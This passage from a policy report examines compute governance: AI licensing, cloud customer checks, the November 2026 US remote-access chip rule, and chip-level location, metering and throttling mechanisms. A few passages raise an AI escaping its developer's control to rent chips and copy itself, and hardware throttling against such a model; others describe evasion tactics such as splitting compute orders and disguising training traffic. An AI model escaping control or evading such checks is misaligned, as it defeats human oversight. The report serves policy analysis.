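Licensing could entrench the companies that already lead. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026) examines a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June, and compares the plan's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders. The fees might matter little to a company that can spend $350 million on a training run, but delay could matter more. If 100,000 rented chips sat idle for 30 days, the company would lose about $120 million. OpenAI or Google could use the chips for other work, while a newcomer with one large project might have nothing else to run.

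A high threshold would limit this burden. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that developers will release about 23 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027, or about two a month. A licensing office would deal with few companies and could examine each application closely. But repeated dealings with the same companies would make regulatory capture more likely. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its test methods together with the companies it tests. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but developers would still hire them.

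The lack of public expertise is the most immediate problem. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, two of the risks officials would most need to judge. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency therefore wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a model. If the agency could block releases, as Anthropic proposed eight days later, the same staff shortage would cause delays or careless approvals.

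Europe is trying to build this capacity. The Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, so the AI Office's 38 new posts amount to little more than one per company. Access to models has depended heavily on the company. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited five months for Anthropic's Mythos but only about a week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

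New federal rules could also leave a temporary gap in regulation. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors' summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The act's own requirements for frameworks, audits and registration would take effect no sooner than a year after enactment. If the ban on state rules took effect before then, large developers would have fewer duties in the meantime than they do now. Khan saw the same risk in OpenAI's plan.

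Licensing could ease the race between American laboratories, which export controls do not affect. A legal requirement would restrain them all at once, without the antitrust risk of a private agreement. Chinese laboratories could remain outside it, though, and fear of losing to China already influences what Washington will accept. According to Slaughter and May, the White House nearly issued its executive order in May but withdrew it over worries about innovation and competitiveness. The order issued in June was still voluntary, and its government review period had been cut from 90 days to 30.

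## Cloud customer checks and controls on rented computing power

A developer can rent AI chips in someone else's data center and use them over the internet. American export rules long covered the hardware but not remote use of it, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s for a site in Shanghai could rent them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was outside its export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

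Chinese companies used the gap. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions that iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. More recently, the White House said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, according to the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. It puts the share at a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, for compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

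Renting also leaves the supplier with more control than selling does. A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer is using and can switch them off, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip or see how the buyer uses it. Heim and Egan therefore advised the US government against barring China from the cloud altogether in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). They expected a ban to push Chinese developers toward domestic chips or less regulated providers, where American officials would have no information or leverage. They preferred to identify the largest customers first and restrict those that posed a danger.

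### Checking the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how customer checks by cloud providers could work. The idea is borrowed from banking, where banks must establish who their customers are and report suspicious activity.

A provider would begin by identifying any customer likely to exceed a compute threshold. It would collect the customer's registration documents, the names of its directors, and the personal details of its key staff and beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it). It would check these against government registries, and ask what the customer wanted the chips for and whether it planned to sublet them.

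The provider would then watch how much the customer used. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into operations:

compute used ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40% of that, as Heim and Egan assume, a customer would need 69 million chip-hours to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, or 48,000 H100s running for 60 days. The scheme includes warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would reach on days 30 and 48. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access.

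Chip-hours overstate the size of a training run, because developers also use rented chips for experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that a project uses two to four times the compute of the training run alone. Some customers would therefore face checks even though none of their models came near the threshold. This error is tolerable if a check involves only some paperwork for them.

Next, the provider would report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include being on the Entity List, unclear sources of funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. Officials could then order the provider to refuse the customer or cut it off. Egan and Heim wanted to require a licence for companies on the Entity List to rent compute above the threshold, but not for other Chinese companies unless evidence of danger emerged.

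The banks' experience suggests that such duties have little effect without penalties. American regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Complying with financial crime rules cost an estimated $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022. Cloud checks should cost far less, since banks must examine an enormous number of customers and transactions, while Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organisations training models on the largest scale.

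### What a provider can see without reading the workload

A cloud provider learns a good deal about a large order before the customer's work starts. In 2023, customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed a cluster for them. An order for one big, tightly connected cluster suggests training, because training a large model requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them, while copies of a finished model can run on small groups of chips in different places.

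Once the chips are running, the pattern of activity gives further clues:

| Signal | Large training run | Serving a model to users |
|---|---|---|
| Outside traffic | Few connections, mostly contained within the cluster | Steady traffic to many internet addresses |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy across the whole cluster, with regular bursts as chips share updates | Heavy only within small groups |
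| Activity over a day | Constant apart from faults | Falls when users are asleep |
| Timing | Chips do the same operations at the same moment | Chips respond to separate requests |

Providers can also use diagnostic tools that show which kinds of calculation a chip is performing. Amazon and others already look for customers who mine cryptocurrency in violation of their terms of service, which shows that automatically detecting a type of workload is practical.

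These signals work best for identifying the pre-training of a language model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers between updates, so a cluster can alternate between patterns typical of training and of inference. A customer could also add false traffic to disguise a training run. Even a perfect classifier would show only that someone is training a large model, not what the model is learning.

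### Two proposals that stalled

The US government took up part of the idea in its 2023 executive order on AI. The order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule by late January 2024 requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. At first, any model above the order's general threshold would count. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to identify their customers.

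The Commerce Department proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it by that December, when The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) predicted another update before the end of the year. The order was revoked in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed.

Congress tried a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, and a Senate version has sponsors from both parties, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, by which time the Commerce Department had decided to act without it.

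### The rule of November 2026

A US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets their role as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

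An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum of the chips' individual scores) to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, including China. The rule also covers customers based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of these places, or if they train models for, or supply models to, a company headquartered in one. Officials will decide applications case by case. ChinaTalk reports that the Bureau expects about a hundred more applications a year and has not said what factors it will weigh.

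The rule counts "linked data centers" together, and a digital link is enough, so an operator can't stay below the limit simply by dividing a customer's chips among its own buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites networked to work as a single whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data.

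The Bureau expects exporters to use customer checks to find out where the computing power will go. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes two layers of checks: the data center screens its customers, including who owns or controls them, and the chip seller must obtain evidence of how it does so. If the data center doesn't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to ask, because they can no longer rely on not knowing.

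If a data center starts renting above the limit to a listed company after the chips are delivered, the operator needs permission, even if someone else imported them. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators who need more American chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift, so the penalty is less certain for an operator that has all the chips it wants.

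Chips used only to recommend products or content, as shops and social media companies do, are exempt if the supplier files a report. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or other new content.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the sales every month. Fedasiuk says the four Asian countries have been hubs for chips that are sent on to China or rented by Chinese laboratories. He finds Brazil harder to explain but mentions its large computing capacity and looser rules on disclosing who runs a business. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

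The same rule formally rescinded the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule (National Law Review, 2026). The older rule would have let a customer import chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. But shipments to almost any customer would have counted towards the older limit, while only computing power for companies from listed countries counts towards the new one.

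The Bureau's legal position may not survive a challenge. It now maintains that a 2023 control already required a licence if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data center's computing power, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers these claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale adds that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A court might ask why the Bureau now thinks its existing powers are enough.

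### How much 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. At 40% of 10^15 operations per second, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and 750 of them perform 3 × 10^17. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the cluster can complete

3 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

in that time. It would take about a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25. The table compares it with two larger clusters.

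| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 13 months | Over 10 years |
| 7,500 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 39 days | 13 months |
| 48,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 days | 60 days |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s running at a third of their peak speed would reach 10^25 operations in under eight months. A training run the size of Grok 4's would still take them more than 30 years, so a company that stays below the limit can't use one such cluster to compete in training the largest models.

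The limit is tighter for newer chips because their 4-bit speed inflates their total processing performance (TPP). By National Law Review's count, 222 of Nvidia's B300 chips fit under the limit. At 8-bit precision, those chips do about as much work as 500 H100s.

The new rule is much stricter than the policy Heim and Egan recommended. They would have checked customers at 10^26 operations and initially restricted only companies on the Entity List. The new rule applies to every company from a listed country, and its capacity threshold is so low that a customer at the threshold would need a decade to perform that many operations. It is also simpler to apply, because a contract states how many chips a customer will get, whereas someone has to keep counting operations for as long as the customer uses the chips.

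A customer who stays under the limit can still do useful work. A few dozen chips can run one copy of a large model, so 750 chips could run perhaps twenty copies. The customer could also fine-tune existing models or test new training methods on a small scale.

### Splitting work between providers

When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split larger sums into smaller ones. A developer could do the same with computing power. If it bought 3 × 10^25 operations from each of four providers, it would use 1.2 × 10^26 in total, but each purchase would be less than a third of the 10^26 threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme.

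The November rule has a similar weakness. Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies, and takes less than half of each data center. Each company is within the limit, yet the laboratory has 7,500 chips. If it used them all in a single training run, the sites might count as linked, but the operators would not necessarily know about one another. The run's efficiency would depend on the technology for training across distant sites. Many other jobs don't need linked sites, including separate experiments, generating synthetic training data and serving users.

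Providers could detect more of this splitting if they compared customers. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. A provider whose customer was near the threshold would learn whether that customer also used a lot of compute elsewhere. However, the developer in the four-provider example uses only 30% of the threshold at each provider, so it might never trigger a comparison. Starting comparisons at 10% of the threshold would catch it but would include many more customers.

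Matching names also fails if the customer uses a different company for each contract. Providers would have to compare the owners behind those companies, but determined customers can hide owners behind nominees. Egan and Heim suggest government spot checks, which seem feasible while few customers rent on this scale. Heim and Egan add a cruder safeguard, in which American providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they had sold to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese contracts could then reveal that customers were splitting their orders, even if no individual provider had noticed.

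American antitrust law is another obstacle, because competing companies would be exchanging information about their customers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Egan and Heim hope for similar guidance on compute. Companies would avoid most of the problem by reporting only to the government.

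### Privacy objections

Cloud customers entrust providers with valuable code and data, and some pay for "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see their work. Customers may fear that checks on who they are will lead to inspection of the work itself. Egan and Heim compare this tension between privacy and oversight to the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI, and warn that intrusive rules would provoke a backlash and drive customers to countries with fewer such rules.

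They reply that their scheme needs only what providers already know from bills and orders. That is a good answer on volume, but it is less convincing for some of their other suggestions, such as tracing where a customer's data goes, and it doesn't address privacy. The scheme would collect birth dates, nationalities and home addresses. It could also count a director's current post at a research institute in a country of concern as a warning sign, so a scientist might attract suspicion for an ordinary academic connection.

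A high threshold limits the harm from customer checks because almost all customers fall below it. But each time regulators lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, more people would come under scrutiny. Sharing customer information between providers to detect split training runs would also widen scrutiny. Private set intersection reduces what companies reveal to each other, but the owners of a wrongly flagged company would still need a way to find out and appeal.

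### Customers the rule does not screen

The November rule is part of the United States' competition with China. If the government enforced it fully and Chinese companies found no substitute, they would lose about a third of the compute they can use to train leading models. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would add six months to the American lead. The gain would be only about two months by the Institute for Progress's figures, in which each doubling of the compute gap adds about three months. The gain would be larger if Chinese laboratories had been about to rent many more chips. As with other export controls, any gain in safety depends on how American developers use the lead.

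For now, Chinese companies can still rent chips in a data center in Virginia, because those chips have never been exported and the rule doesn't cover them. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. It also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule vigorously, because a week after the rule appeared, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang.

The rule offers almost no protection against misuse. A seller must check whether a data center's customers have ties to listed countries, but doesn't have to check whether they are dangerous. A criminal in Ohio or an extremist group in France can pass that test, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that data centers in places like Europe may still serve ordinary customers. Even a malicious group in a listed country could rent the few dozen chips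 it needed without approaching the limit.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that their main scheme would also miss these customers, because some dangerous models need little compute. They also mention a tiered version, with a light identity check for every customer and a full investigation only for the largest. The light check would do more against misuse, since it would deter some attackers and leave a trail for investigators. It wouldn't stop someone with a clean record or a stolen identity. The check could also make it harder for an AI system that had escaped its developer's control to rent chips and copy itself.

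General customer checks could help against uncontrolled training runs, which the November rule doesn't address. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their providers' records would let a regulator check what the laboratories report. Providers' records could also reveal an unknown company that rented 48,000 chips for two months. Google trains on its own hardware and has no outside provider to report on it, so Egan and Heim suggest that large companies keep equivalent records of their internal use.

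## Mechanisms built into chips

Export rules and customer checks depend on people telling the truth about where chips are and who uses them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to an AI chip that reports, verifies or limits the chip's location or use. It could keep working after the exporter has lost track of the chip, and could also cover companies that train on their own hardware, as Google does.

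*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty governance mechanisms by readiness. The mechanisms it rates most ready, such as inspections and cloud billing records, mostly work outside the chip. A "near-term" mechanism needs more engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is a mechanism that there is no clear way to build. The table gives the ratings for the chip-based proposals.

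| Mechanism | Whom the parties must trust | Readiness | Danger it addresses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Chip designer and operators of the timing servers | Near-term | Racing, through export controls |
| Usage metering | Chip designer and whoever collects the readings | Requires R&D | Uncontrolled runs at known laboratories |
| Workload attestation | Chip designer and whoever judges the evidence | Requires R&D | Racing, through agreements |
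| Limits on links between chips | Chip designer | Speculative | Racing, through export controls |
| Licences that expire | Whoever issues the licences | Requires R&D | Racing and hidden training runs |
| Throttling | Whoever can trigger it | Requires R&D | Models that escape their developer's control |
| Programmable guarantees (flexHEG) | Designers and factories that rivals can inspect | Requires R&D | Racing, through agreements |

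Misuse is missing from the last column because an attacker needs only a few dozen chips and could use old ones that lack these functions.

### How a location check works

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. GPS would be simpler, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that its signals can't get through data-center walls and are easy to fake. A chip company or regulator instead sets up "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and returns it. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

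maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, it has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. The larger figure is safer for enforcement, because a smuggler could use a faster radio link for part of the route.

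Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is not in Hainan or on the mainland. Bangkok is only about 800 kilometres from the Chinese province of Yunnan, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 5 milliseconds to show the same.

Indirect cable routes and busy network equipment add delay, so a chip can look farther away than it is, but not closer. A smuggler could put another computer beside the landmark, but without the key, that computer would have to forward each message to the real chip and wait for the answer.

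Regulators can catch smuggling without knowing a chip's exact location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates full proof of location from the easier task of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. It concludes that the easier version is probably worth adding as soon as possible. Cost estimates range from less than $1 million over several years, for a few dozen landmark servers, to $2.5–12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Both are far less than the $2.5 billion value of the servers in the Super Micro smuggling case.

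CNAS points out that the checks would identify which chips had gone missing and which exporters had handled them. Investigators could then start with a serial number instead of reconstructing a route from shipping records. Someone would still have to follow up, because a chip that doesn't respond may be in China, broken or unplugged.

A successful location check proves only that a particular chip was near a particular server at a given time. The chip would send the same reply whether it was training a model, serving users or doing nothing. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese laboratory rents over the internet would pass, and so would one that an American laboratory is using for a reckless training run.

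### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool for locating its chips. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the company first demonstrated it privately, as optional software that estimated a chip's position from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The tool became part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service that Nvidia announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026.

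The customer installs a small program on its servers that sends Nvidia data on the chips' temperature, power use, faults and activity. Nvidia describes the program as read-only and has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects. In a daily integrity check, each chip signs a report on its firmware and settings, and Nvidia compares the report with the expected values. The check confirms that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but it doesn't identify the model the chip is training.

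The integrity check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Hopper hardware can probably still support location checks, since researchers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s.

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary for its first year. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip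 export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department will be able to use the location data in audits.

This approach suits cases like Megaspeed, where nobody has established what happened to about 50,000 processors. But the requirement doesn't cover other foreign buyers, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

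Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Even if each had the power of two and a half H100s, they would amount to less than 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the chips belong to American companies such as Lambda, where smuggling is less of a concern.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the pending defense package, would legally require location checks. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed any of the three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

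The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, so it wouldn't necessarily require the delay method. Rehman (2026), who quotes that version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that scheduled inspections give smugglers time to move things. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) calls location signals from the chip the hardest option to evade, and adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, also found them the cheapest.

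The March version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism on exported chips, twice as long as the original bill of May 2025 allowed. The department would have another year to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two years after that to require them, so they might not arrive until four years after the act became law. Companies would have to report any chip whose location they couldn't confirm and any evidence of tampering. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

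In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. But Nvidia now requires its foreign customers to use location software, which makes it hard for the company to argue that the basic idea doesn't work.

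### Counting operations and proving what ran

To check compliance with a training-compute threshold, a regulator needs to know how many operations the chips have performed. An H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and power, which engineers use to find faults. In the earlier example of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 H100s, the operation counter on each chip would rise by an average of 5 × 10^21. If the laboratory had reported a run half that size, inspectors could detect the difference from the readings, provided that they saw every chip and could separate training from other work.

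Existing counters would not convince a suspicious regulator because they are too easy to manipulate. Their designers never meant them to resist the chip's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more secure design, though nobody has built a working version. Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each track a share of the permitted operations. Ten thousand circuits with 40,000 transistors each would use half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

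A count can verify only the size of a run, not its content. With workload attestation, a chip would also produce signed evidence of the program it ran. This would build on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip would load the program into this area, compute a digital fingerprint of the code and sign the fingerprint. A developer could then prove that it had run a certain safety test and got a certain result, or had stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the model.

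The H100 has a sealed environment, but its confidential-computing system didn't support work spread across several chips, and a large training run needs thousands. Sealed environments also have a poor security record. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's version, SGX, by measuring its side effects or disturbing its power supply.

Another method would check training after the fact. During the run, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector would pick an interval, repeat that part of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. To stop the developer from inventing the record, firmware on the chips would regularly store fingerprints of the weights. Inspectors would then check that the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched the declared run. Neither side would want to hand its model to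 the other, so the comparison could take place on a computer that both trust. Researchers still have to develop versions that are secure and efficient.

For now, inspectors can get some of this information from outside the chip, using the kinds of signals that cloud providers already see. In cooperative tests, software used such signals to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested this method against a developer trying to disguise the work.

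### Limits, licences and throttling

Some proposals would restrict what chips can do instead of reporting how they are used. One would sell chips in fixed sets that exchange data quickly among themselves but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with any chip outside the set. That is less than a six-hundredth of the link speed cutoff in the original 2022 export rule. The buyer could run models on each set but couldn't easily join many sets to train a large one. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, recommends fixed sets to prevent unauthorised training on exported chips. Fixed sets would do little to hinder misuse, and new training methods that need less communication between chips may make them ineffective.

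A licence that expires would give the issuer more power. Under offline licensing, each chip would accept a signed permit for a certain amount of work. When the permit ran out, the chip would drop to 1% of its normal speed. An 88-day training run would then take 24 years. Intel has sold processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic idea has a commercial precedent.

In 2027, Foster plans to propose a licensing system that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before going online. The authorities could then stop a smuggled chip without finding it, by not renewing its licence. The same would apply to a hidden training project that depended on licensed chips.

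Throttling would slow a chip while it was running. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) tested this on a simulated Nvidia A100 by restricting the L2 cache, a store of fast memory on the chip. With an eighth of the normal cache, the main calculation for reading a prompt took about five times as long, but the one for writing an answer was barely affected. Delaying the cache's responses mainly slowed the writing calculation instead, so a useful throttle would need both methods. The changes would need little extra circuitry and take effect within a fraction of a millisecond.

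Ma and Forzani want throttling to work even against a model that has gained control of its own computer, using hardware controls that the model couldn't reach through software. A person or a detector on the chip would first have to notice the problem, and Ma and Forzani leave that to other research. Throttling would give people time to investigate, but it wouldn't contain a large group of agents. Five hundred agents at a fifth of their normal speed can still do as much as a hundred at full speed.

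### Guarantees that rivals could trust

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second "guarantee processor", which would monitor everything entering and leaving the chip and enforce rules that the parties could update. If anyone opened the enclosure, the guarantee processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

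A flexHEG could also help prove that a chip was not used for a secret training run. If signed records accounted for all of the chip's operations over a month, none would be left for such a run. Monitoring all of the chip's traffic might slow it down, and no published work has measured by how much.

Rivals would have to trust the guarantee processor itself. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless their results matched. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to cheat, but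 either bloc might be able to disable the chips by secretly making its own processor disagree.

Factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone has compromised n devices, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is:

1 − 0.999^n

If inspectors have a 0.1% chance of picking any given device, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a chance of over 99.9% if 10,000 are compromised. Sampling would therefore work well against a secret training run, which needs many thousands of chips, but badly against the theft of a model's weights, which might take only one compromised device.

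### Objections from buyers and sellers

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could act as backdoors into Chinese systems. Nvidia denied it and published a statement opposing backdoors and kill switches in general. It had a commercial reason, because foreign customers who distrust its chips may buy from competitors.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favour of the bill, replies that the act forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only says that nobody may interpret the act as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A location check needs neither, so the objection doesn't apply to the check itself. It is more reasonable to fear that further controls will follow. Foster's proposal would make chips depend on a licence, and in June the US government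 used an export-control directive to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. Foreign buyers could reasonably wonder whether it would someday do the same with chips. If several governments had to approve a shutdown together, no single one could abuse it, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

Critics also fear that new security features will create security holes. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), for example, is subtitled "Building an Attack Surface". The danger depends on the mechanism. A delay check reveals an approximate location and doesn't need access to the customer's data, and outsiders can inspect the code of a read-only program like Nvidia's. Licensing is riskier, because anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could issue permits to smuggled chips, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down a country's data centers.

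Lost sales are a smaller problem for now. Huawei produces only a small fraction of Nvidia's output, so most foreign buyers have no alternative supplier. Some may welcome location checks. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips, though he worried that the new rules could vilify an entire region. The risk to sales will grow if Chinese chips improve, and it is greater for a mechanism that can switch a chip off than for one that reports its location.

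### Tampering and the wait for new chips

A chip's owner can attack it in private, with no time limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides potential attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid the rules would mostly look for software flaws, many of which existing protections can address. A well-funded criminal group could measure a chip's power use to discover its keys, or disturb its voltage to make it accept a false licence. According to the paper, circuits as small as 40,000 transistors probably don't have enough room for defences against such attacks. A state could open the chip and rewire it with specialised equipment.

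Physical attacks are slow, which limits the damage. A smuggler who extracts one chip's key can fake only that chip's location, and rewiring thousands of chips one at a time is impractical even for a state. Sabotage at the factory is more dangerous because it can affect a whole production run. The paper concludes that governance chips don't need to be unbreakable, as long as cheating is more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, and cheating by a state leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

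Time is a harder problem because secure metering and guarantee processors need new hardware, although location software can reach some chips already in use. One estimate cited in the paper is that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. If companies started in early 2027, the chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, the critical period that Amodei expects may have passed, and China may depend less on foreign chips.

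Older chips would remain a loophole even if new ones had built-in guarantees. Completing a training run of 10^26 operations in two months takes 48,000 H100s, which is only 0.3% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. An agreement would therefore also have to register or retire old chips.

These delays matter less for export controls, because the United States can start checking chip locations with existing software and benefits from each smuggled chip it identifies. An agreement to limit training would also require verifying what the chips are being used for, and this would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Even if the United States and China could locate all of each other's chips, American officials wouldn't know whether Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia was serving users or training a model above the limit, and Chinese officials wouldn't know this about Colossus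 2.

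## International caps on training and the hidden project

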